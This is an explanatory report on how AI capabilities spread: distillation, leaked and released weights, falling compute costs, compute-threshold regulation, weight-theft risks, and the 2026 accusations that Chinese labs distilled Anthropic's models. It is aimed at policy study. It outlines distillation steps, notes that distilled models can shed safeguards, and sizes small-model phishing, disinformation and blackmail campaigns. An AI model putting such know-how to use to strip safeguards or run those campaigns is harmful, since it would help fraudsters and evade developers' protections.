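The main limitation of the $600 figure is that it left out the cost of both models that Alpaca depended on. The comparison also covered only single exchanges, the judges had built one of the models, and Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 seemed to. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's authors, told The Stanford Daily in *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that much of Alpaca's performance probably came from LLaMA. He did not expect the work to change how the companies competed. The experiment, an early case of distillation, showed that the last step was cheap once somebody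 else had paid for the expensive ones.

Taori and colleagues recognised that the recipe alone would show people, including malicious ones, what was feasible. They released it anyway, for the sake of research, and reasoned that once it was public, the data and code added little risk. They asked Meta before publishing any weights. They also put up a public demonstration with a content filter, but soon took it down, partly because of the cost and partly because the filter wasn't good enough. Anyone with LLaMA's weights could still follow the recipe.

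### "We have no moat"

Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, drew a bolder conclusion than Hashimoto did. In early April 2023 he circulated a document inside the company arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", the investor Warren Buffett's word for a lasting advantage over competitors. According to Fortune's (2023) summary, the document argued that Google had been watching OpenAI while both were losing ground to open models such as LLaMA. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked document in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepted that the memo was genuine but rejected its conclusion.

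The memo was half right. Others kept getting close to the leaders, but the leaders kept improving their models, and closed models were still ahead in 2026. Alpaca could not have settled the question, because it showed that outsiders could cheaply improve a model they had been given, whereas Cottier's figures covered the cost of building one from scratch.

Meta soon stopped trying to choose who could have its models. It deliberately released Llama 2 for anyone to download in July 2023, five months after the first LLaMA, and did the same with Llama 3 in April 2024 and the much larger Llama 3.1 in July 2024 (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). The leak had shown that vetting researchers didn't work, and it may have changed Meta's mind, but Meta also had a commercial motive. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models himself, lists Meta among the supporters whose reasons are commercial. Big companies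 gain when the products used alongside their own become cheap.

Meta's licence for Llama includes an acceptable use policy and requires products built on the model to carry the Llama name. The licence for Muse Spark Open, a more recent Meta model, also requires a separate agreement with large businesses that sell access to the model. Lambert notes that the courts have barely tested such terms. They may bind a company that has something to lose in court, but they are unlikely to deter an anonymous fraudster.

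### A problem for regulators

In 2019, the argument over GPT-2 was about what a responsible laboratory should publish. By July 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues described the spread of capabilities as a problem for regulators, it was clear that one laboratory's choices could do little to stop capabilities from spreading. Two students had copied GPT-2, well-funded rivals had matched GPT-3 within months, and LLaMA had leaked despite a controlled release. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, had worked on the staged release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, and Markus Anderljung had commented on Cottier's study.

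The "Proliferation Problem" matters to regulators because people can avoid the safeguards a law imposes on one developer by using an equivalent model that lacks them. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted rules to apply from development onwards. They called for safety standards, a duty to register and report on advanced models, and an authority able to enforce compliance, perhaps through licences to deploy or even develop such models. They thought self-regulation by companies could be a start but was unlikely to be enough.

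The rules would also have to cover developers who follow the leading firms. The paper suggests looking first at models trained with very large amounts of compute, since these are the most likely to have new capabilities. But better data and methods can produce the same capability with less compute. Once someone has found a dangerous capability, regulators should be able to identify later training runs that are likely to reproduce it, even if the resulting models are far behind the frontier by then.

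This proposal was awkward because several of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and a company with many lawyers can obtain a licence more easily than a group like EleutherAI. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned of overregulation, and conceded that the models in use in 2023 did not yet appear to have capabilities that severely threatened public safety. They asked governments to prepare for the next models because the earlier, mostly harmless ones had spread so quickly.

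### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. Rethink Priorities estimated that compute for the largest practical use of a GPT-3-like model would cost about a fifth as much as the compute to develop it, so stolen weights would have removed most of the expense and the need for an experienced training team. Cottier had urged the top developers to spend more on security, even though he knew of no significant thefts.

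Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined the danger in detail in their 2024 work for RAND. They identified 38 distinct routes to a developer's weights, some through computer systems and others through staff or buildings. Because a defence against one route may do nothing about the next, they graded a developer's security by the kind of attacker it should be able to keep out:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
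|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional working alone for some weeks |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a disloyal employee |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state's hackers |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states |

*Securing AI Model Weights* recommends some simple measures: keeping few copies of the weights, limiting how many people can access them, and monitoring the systems that hold them. According to the report, reaching the highest security level would probably take years of further investment.

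By late 2026 there was still little public evidence of actual theft. LLaMA hardly counts, since Meta gave the files to people it had approved and the leak came after that. The charges against the former OpenAI engineer concern recorded conversations rather than weights. The lack of confirmed cases offers limited reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

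Outsiders know little more about the defences. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had tightened security when it released Claude Opus 4, partly by limiting how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It aimed to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers, and did not claim it could keep out the most capable governments.

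## 2023 and 2024: what falling costs do to the number of capable developers

Even if nobody publishes, leaks or steals a model, the cost of training an equally good one keeps falling. In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that falls like this help smaller developers, because they can now afford what only the leaders could afford before. But the leaders benefit as well, so a capability can spread to many developers without any of them catching up.

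### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Pilz and colleagues use "compute efficiency" to mean how much performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute. It rises partly because hardware gets cheaper. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing speed a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Algorithms also improve, so training takes fewer operations. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months. Together these trends would cut the cost of reaching that accuracy about 3.6-fold a year, close to the actual fall from $1,000 to $5 in four years.

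The same idea takes one line of algebra. A developer invests i dollars, and hardware turns the money into a number of operations, f_h(i). Algorithms then turn the operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions rise over time, so the same investment buys more performance each year. Performance here means a technical measure, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as writing a working program. Performance tends to climb smoothly, but a capability can appear suddenly once performance passes a certain level.

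### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

Rising compute efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets every developer, including the leader, reach a higher level with the same money (the performance effect).

Suppose, for illustration, that a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. The last column of the table shows the leader's effective compute, meaning its compute multiplied by the efficiency gains since the start.

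| Years since the capability appeared | Cost of training a model that has it | Effective compute of a leader still spending $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1× |
| 1 | $33 million | 3× |
| 2 | $11 million | 9× |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 27× |
| 4 | $1.2 million | 81× |

A follower with $11 million to spend gets the capability after two years. The leader still has nine times as much effective compute, because it still has nine times as much money, so falling costs have not narrowed the gap. But somebody who only wants the original capability, for instance to break into a company's network, doesn't need to close the gap.

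The threefold rate is close to a real case. Pilz and colleagues report that two years after GPT-3 came out, the company Mosaic said it could match the model's performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

The model predicts that the biggest spenders will usually reach dangerous capabilities first. By the time a smaller company can reach a dangerous capability X, the leader may have reached a worse one. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary by Heim and Pilz for the research organisation GovAI, calls the interval before many others have X the "critical period", which is another name for preparation time.

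The leader can also use its better model for defence, for example to find security holes before others can exploit them with weaker models. Defence may be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. A specialised biological model could also be dangerous without being expensive to train, since AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute.

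### When the lead grows

The basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers get the same efficiency improvements, and that they use only models they have trained themselves. The paper then relaxes all three assumptions.

Leaders have raised their spending quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Our latest work* (2026), a digest from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the leader in the illustration quadrupled its spending, its next capability would cost $400 million. A developer with $10 million could afford that capability after 3.4 years, compared with 2.1 years for the first one.

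Better methods let a company do the same work for less, but Epoch AI argued in 2025 that they also make big training runs more attractive, because each run yields a better model. The efficient methods behind DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, should also work at the largest scales, so the leaders can use them too. Distillation, by contrast, mainly widens access.

Improvements don't reach everybody equally either. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in detail but almost nothing about GPT-4's. Unpublished methods spread only when they leak, when staff change jobs, or when somebody else discovers them. Some of the largest companies also design their own chips, and probably pay less to use them than outsiders do. Secrecy and in-house chips widen the lead, whereas publishing a model's weights lets others skip the cost of training.

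### Ceilings, lock-in and direct contests

A performance ceiling shrinks the leader's performance lead over smaller developers. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further efficiency barely improves the leader's results, while smaller developers keep approaching the same limit. Usefulness can also reach a ceiling, as when a voice control has to recognise only 20 commands and gets no more useful when its model learns rare words. Steeply diminishing returns have a similar effect even without a definite limit.

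When a leading developer nears the ceiling on a capability, it can no longer count on having a better model than an attacker's to defend against misuse. It may still be able to run more copies than the attacker, but much then depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence.

In a winner-takes-all market, a company can keep its customers after losing its technical lead. Pilz and colleagues cite Google building its chatbot, then called Bard, into its search engine and office software, which makes switching inconvenient. Early profits can also pay for economies of scale. These advantages protect the leader's sales but do not stop other developers from acquiring the capability.

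A small lead is more valuable when models compete directly. A trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit, and in court the better argument may win the whole case. Leaders may therefore keep dominating these fields even when their models are only a little better.

### How fast costs are really falling

The threefold rate matches an influential 2024 estimate of how quickly the compute needed for the main phase of training was falling. More recent estimates are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the annual fall at 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025, and forecasts a fall of about twentyfold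 over the following year, with a range of twofold to 200-fold.

The table applies Ho's range to the $100 million capability. It counts only better algorithms and data, so cheaper chips would shorten the waits a little.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait until $10 million is enough | Wait until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end) | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3× (2024 estimate) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
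| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50× (high end) | 7 months | 14 months |

The range is so wide because the data are poor. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, and a common method is to draw a line through the few models that reached a given score with the least compute. A single pair of models can then produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

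Ho has doubts about the tenfold figure too. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold progress each year would make it a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Better training data probably accounts for much of the gain. In a simpler comparison, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad knowledge test, which implies a lower rate of two- to fivefold a year. A gain of several-fold a year seems well supported, but any more exact figure is a guess.

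Small developers may also gain less from better algorithms than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important improvements help mainly at large scale. With only 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of better algorithms may have brought only a twentyfold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware. An earlier estimate of the gain from algorithms for the field as a whole was 22,000-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates yearly gains of about four- to fivefold when calibrated on Meta's early Llama models. It assumes that scale makes no difference, because there is too little data to test this.

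If the finding holds, it helps the leaders. But it rests on very small experiments, extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. It also gives little reason to worry less about serious followers, since a gaming chip can perform 10¹⁶ operations in minutes and a developer with $10 million works at a vastly larger scale.

### Frontier performance on a gaming computer

The hardware needed to run someone else's released model is also getting very cheap. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models able to run on a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 matched the best models of any kind from six to 12 months earlier.

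The researchers first calculated the largest model that would fit in the chip's memory with its weights rounded to save space. For Nvidia's RTX 5090, this was about 40 billion parameters. They then compared the trend for the best models up to that size with the trend at the frontier. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on the science questions in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% the following July.

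The real lag is probably somewhat longer. Developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, and the memory calculation assumed fairly short conversations, but models that reason at length need more memory. A good score on science questions also doesn't show that a small model can carry out a long task on its own.

People without a suitable chip can pay for access instead. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year.

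### What small models could be used for

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), RAND researcher Prateek Puri asks how much harm somebody could do with a model of under 30 billion parameters. Puri first collected the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight language models from a public leaderboard. The model size needed to average 35% across six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year.

Puri then estimated the computing needed to automate four kinds of campaign, using real cases to set their scale. One was modeled on a 2015 fraud in which people posing as employees cost the network company Ubiquiti more than $46 million. The simulated version sent about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks. Another copied a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 divisive tweets about Brexit. The other two were voice-cloning fraud with real-time replies and the mass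 production of fake nude images for blackmail.

Puri measured how much computing work each piece of text, sound or image took on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied the assumed numbers of posts and emails by thousands at a time. For every campaign, one V100 or one high-end Apple chip could handle much of the estimated range. Ten V100s, which together cost some thousands of dollars second-hand, could handle more than even the highest estimates, which included a tenfold margin for work the simulation had missed.

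This is good evidence that a shortage of computing power will not stop such campaigns. It is weaker evidence that small models would make them succeed, because Puri simulated the workload but not the victims' response. Puri accepts that models of this size are not fully proven, but cites an experiment in which models with as few as seven billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. The phishing simulation also assumes that the attacker already controls the necessary email accounts. Criminals carried out the Ubiquiti fraud in 2015 without a language model, so the added danger is that more people could attempt one. The study offers little evidence about weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

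### The trouble with a fixed compute threshold

Falling costs complicate any rule that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model may pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

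Regulators like such thresholds because developers can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. But a dangerous capability that first takes 10²⁶ operations to train would fall below the EU's threshold in about two years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and in one year if it improved tenfold.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation, argues that these rules belong to a "Big Compute" era in which capable models need huge, visible data centres. As models shrink, dangerous ones can fall under the threshold, where developers largely decide for themselves whether their models are safe. They also become easier to hide. Supporters of thresholds reply that regulators can adjust them, but Kembery objects that nobody has said clearly what evidence and procedures this would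 take.

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. *Certified Safe* (2024) points out that cheaper hardware brings more firms above the threshold every year, which could overwhelm the regulator even as efficient and dangerous models stay below it. Lowering the threshold would add to the regulator's workload. Controls on chips have a similar problem. Puri calculates that a single academic experiment in predicting protein structures uses enough computing to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content, so a limit low enough to stop someone producing that content would also block the research.

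The best reply comes from Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. Because the compute used to train notable models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, this would normally mean raising the threshold. They suggest 10²⁶ operations, with a review twice a year. In their view, once a capability has spread to cheaper models, regulators should turn to other tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort. The AI Act already lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

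This is a sensible use of a threshold, but it means accepting much of Kembery's argument. A rule aimed at the top 20 models can reveal which capabilities are coming, but by design it will miss most of the developers who reach them later. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote both this study and the 2023 paper on compute efficiency, has consistently said that overseeing the biggest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

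Training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability, even at the frontier. GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. Models can also become more capable by spending longer on each answer, which training compute doesn't measure. Erben and colleagues accept that their approach would fail if developers could keep improving old models with little extra compute, though they saw no sign of this in 2025.

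*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that control through compute would probably become infeasible altogether once one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. That is still a long way off. At roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, a gaming chip would need about 30,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. To cut this to one year, efficiency would have to improve tenfold a year for about four and a half years, or threefold a year for more than nine. Efficiency may improve more slowly on small machines.

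## January 2025 to late 2026: how developers with less compute keep close

Falling costs help both leaders and followers, so they cannot explain how a company with a tenth of a leader's compute stays close behind. The best-known example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, released four months earlier. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer.

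### What R1 matched and what it cost

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December 2024. The key step, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1*, was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever worked. The team used questions with answers that a program could check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt earned a reward, r. The team then compared each reward with the rest of its group:

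advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, and training makes the right attempts more likely. The usual alternative needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how good an attempt is. Comparing attempts within the group makes that second model unnecessary. An experimental version trained this way went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students.

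DeepSeek listed 11 scores for both R1 and the December 2024 version of o1, and o1 was ahead on six. R1 got 79.8% on AIME against o1's 79.2%. R1 got 71.5% against 75.7% on the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and 30.1% against 47.0% on a test of factual recall. Epoch AI (2025) guessed that o1 was still slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish results that make their own models look good.

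Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵. The R1 figure is fairly solid. A common rule is to count six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. V3, the model R1 was built on, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations before the reasoning stage. The o1 figure is speculative. It is based on the assumptions that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute, so the true ratio of o1's training compute to R1's could be quite different from ten.

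Popular accounts made R1 sound much cheaper than it was. CTV News reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training it. That figure covers only the steps that turned V3 into R1, which took 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour. Training V3 had taken about 2.66 million hours, or $5.3 million at the same rate. The combined cost of about $5.6 million still leaves out experiments, failed runs, data and salaries. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, makes the same point about Anthropic, which spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had to raise billions to run the company.

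People also misread R1's price. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI thought that most of the difference was OpenAI's profit margin. It saw no evidence for the suspicion that DeepSeek was hiding its real costs, and considered the reported cost of training V3, if anything, high for a model of that design. The training run really was cheap, but that figure left out what DeepSeek had spent to become capable of it.

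### Inventing better methods

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI considers three ways to make up for such a disadvantage: inventing better methods, copying known ones, and distillation. Each narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than it helps leaders.

A developer short of compute has good reason to look for savings, and a failed experiment wastes less compute on a small training run than on a huge one. DeepSeek developed the group comparison described above and a way to compress the data a model stores about the text it has already processed. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, credits new designs for the performance of Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. According to the Chinese news report *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient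 as its previous generation. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, added that a new training procedure gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as would normally take 40 trillion. These are the company's own figures, and they compare K3 with ordinary practice or Moonshot's earlier work, so they don't show that its methods are better than the unpublished ones at OpenAI or Anthropic.

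Leading firms are better equipped to invent new methods because they have more compute and can pay researchers more. An idea that works in a small test may fail at scale, and finding out takes compute, which is why AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. An early-career researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI produced most of the biggest advances, including the first reasoning model. When DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes a good method, the leaders can use it too.

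Epoch AI therefore expects invention to favour the leaders, if it favours anyone. That seems right on average, though an individual follower can still gain a lot by betting on the right idea.

### Copying known methods

Copying is cheaper than inventing because someone else has already run the failed experiments. Researchers talk to each other and change jobs, and outsiders can often reconstruct a method from what little its inventor has published. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough to make others try it, as happened with GPT-3.

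Academics built RoseTTAFold, a rough equivalent of AlphaFold 2, within seven months, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. It scored 80.3 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the compute. Reasoning models spread even faster. Several companies had their own within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic, itself a leading firm, needed only about two weeks.

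Copying has a weakness as a way to catch up, because leaders can also copy followers. It is also slower than it looks. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

If followers caught up mainly by copying, they could skip many experiments and put most of their compute into final training runs. MiniMax and Z.AI disclosed their spending in January 2026, before listing their shares, and Epoch AI found that final runs took only a minority of the research compute at both. MiniMax's share was still high enough to be consistent with catching up being cheaper, but Z.AI's was not, and two companies are too few to settle the question.

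### How distillation works

Distillation is different because it uses the leader's finished model. A leader has no stronger model to learn from, although it can distil its own large models into cheaper ones. DeepSeek did the same with R1, and since it published the details, its experiment is a good guide to the steps:

1. The developer collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, preferably with answers it can check.
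2. The stronger model, the teacher, answers each prompt, often several times and with its working shown.
3. The developer throws out bad answers. DeepSeek kept only correct ones in its reasoning data and removed those that were hard to read or mixed languages. This left about 600,000 examples of reasoning, to which it added 200,000 on other subjects, such as writing and translation.
4. The weaker model, the student, trains on the result. It predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and each adjustment to its weights makes the teacher's next token more likely. DeepSeek's students went through the data two or three times.
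5. The student can then go through reinforcement learning, as R1 did, and learn from its own successes and mistakes. DeepSeek skipped this step for its students, though it expected that the step would improve them a lot.

Strictly speaking, distillation means training the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, but a paying customer usually sees only the teacher's text. The teacher's reasoning is valuable because the student can learn from it how to reach an answer. Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that this might be why OpenAI kept o1's reasoning private. A teacher can also grade the student's attempts or create tasks for it to practise on.

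### What the student keeps

DeepSeek's students included four of Alibaba's Qwen models. The table compares their scores, in per cent, with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write out long reasoning.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
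| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student kept most of R1's ability with about a twentieth of its parameters. Smaller students lost more, and the loss varied by subject. The smallest still beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scored well below it in science and coding. Its score on GPQA-Diamond was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

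Some of that unevenness comes from the choice of student models. The two smallest started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, so their mathematics scores are only partly due to R1. The larger two started from general-purpose versions.

Guo and colleagues tested whether a small model could do as well without distillation from a stronger one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. They concluded that small models gain more from distillation than from reinforcement learning alone, but that going beyond the best existing models may still take bigger base models and more reinforcement learning.

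All of these tests have answers that a computer can check. They are poor measures of broad knowledge, which small models have less room to store. OpenAI's distilled "mini" models are often weaker on tests of broad knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities.

### How much data it takes and how much compute it saves

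DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 3,400 times as much text. Distillation can therefore use very little data by industry standards, provided the student model has already been trained on trillions of tokens.

The saving in compute is harder to estimate. On GPQA-Diamond, the R1 students matched models whose main training had taken several times as much compute, and on MATH the saving was a hundredfold or more. Such a big difference between two tests suggests that the figures depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI also looked for cases in which a model stayed good at many things:

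- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of the recipe, so this is an upper limit on what it contributed.
- OpenAI's mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The parameter counts are guesses based on how fast the models run, and on some tests the mini models do a lot worse.

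One case measures tokens and the other parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. From this thin evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold for broad abilities, and by much more for a narrow one. A threefold cut would reduce a tenfold compute disadvantage to about 3.3-fold. The follower would still have to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes compute and practice tasks. Leaders can also limit distillation by keeping their strongest models from the public.

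For the spread of a single dangerous capability, the narrow saving matters more than the broad one.

### The accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. The table gives the number of exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) alleged in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The last column converts these to tokens at 10,000 per exchange, a rough guess by Nathan Lambert that Epoch AI also uses.

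| Company | Exchanges alleged | What it allegedly sought | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | 130 billion |

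If these numbers are right, MiniMax had far more data than DeepSeek needed to distil R1. Lambert thought data on that scale could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. DeepSeek's alleged total is smaller than the amount it used to train its own student models, so it can't have copied Claude wholesale, but using Claude to grade answers might have helped considerably.

Anthropic said it had traced the traffic with high confidence, in some cases to named researchers, and that other companies had seen the same activity. MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. These details make the charge more credible, but Anthropic did not publish the records behind them, and it has a commercial interest in the matter and has long supported chip controls. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, placed the accusation within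 a long argument over the line between fraud and normal industry practice.

Anthropic also warned that models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep the original safeguards. This is plausible because a distilled model learns refusals only if its training data includes them, though its developer can add new safeguards.

DeepSeek's researchers say that they trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books. They say some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that they did not add such answers on purpose. They also took a Qwen mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1 existed, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone. It then scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. So a model can learn to reason better without training on a reasoning model's output, although this doesn't show what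 went into DeepSeek's later models.

Outsiders have tried to identify which models' outputs a developer trained on by counting words and phrases that particular models overuse. On this evidence, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs. The web is now full of machine-written text, so any developer that collects web pages will pick some up.

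### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale. He did not present evidence that Fable 5's outputs had been used to train K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

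A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. China's government rejected the claim and said the country's AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

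Xian's argument is good against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5's outputs, but weaker against the claim that those outputs helped late in its training. Distillation usually happens at that stage, and DeepSeek's main reinforcement learning runs for R1 took less than 12 days in total. The same work might take longer for K3, which has about four times as many parameters as R1, but Moonshot may also have had more time than Xian allowed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous blogger, dates Fable 5's launch to 37 days before K3's. Fable 5's release date has no bearing on Anthropic's February charge, which concerned earlier Claude models.

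A day before Kratsios spoke, Huang had denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model. His denial did not rule out that Moonshot had trained on Claude's answers. Even Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and attacked K3's release on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance, 李 reports.

### What the Chinese documents show

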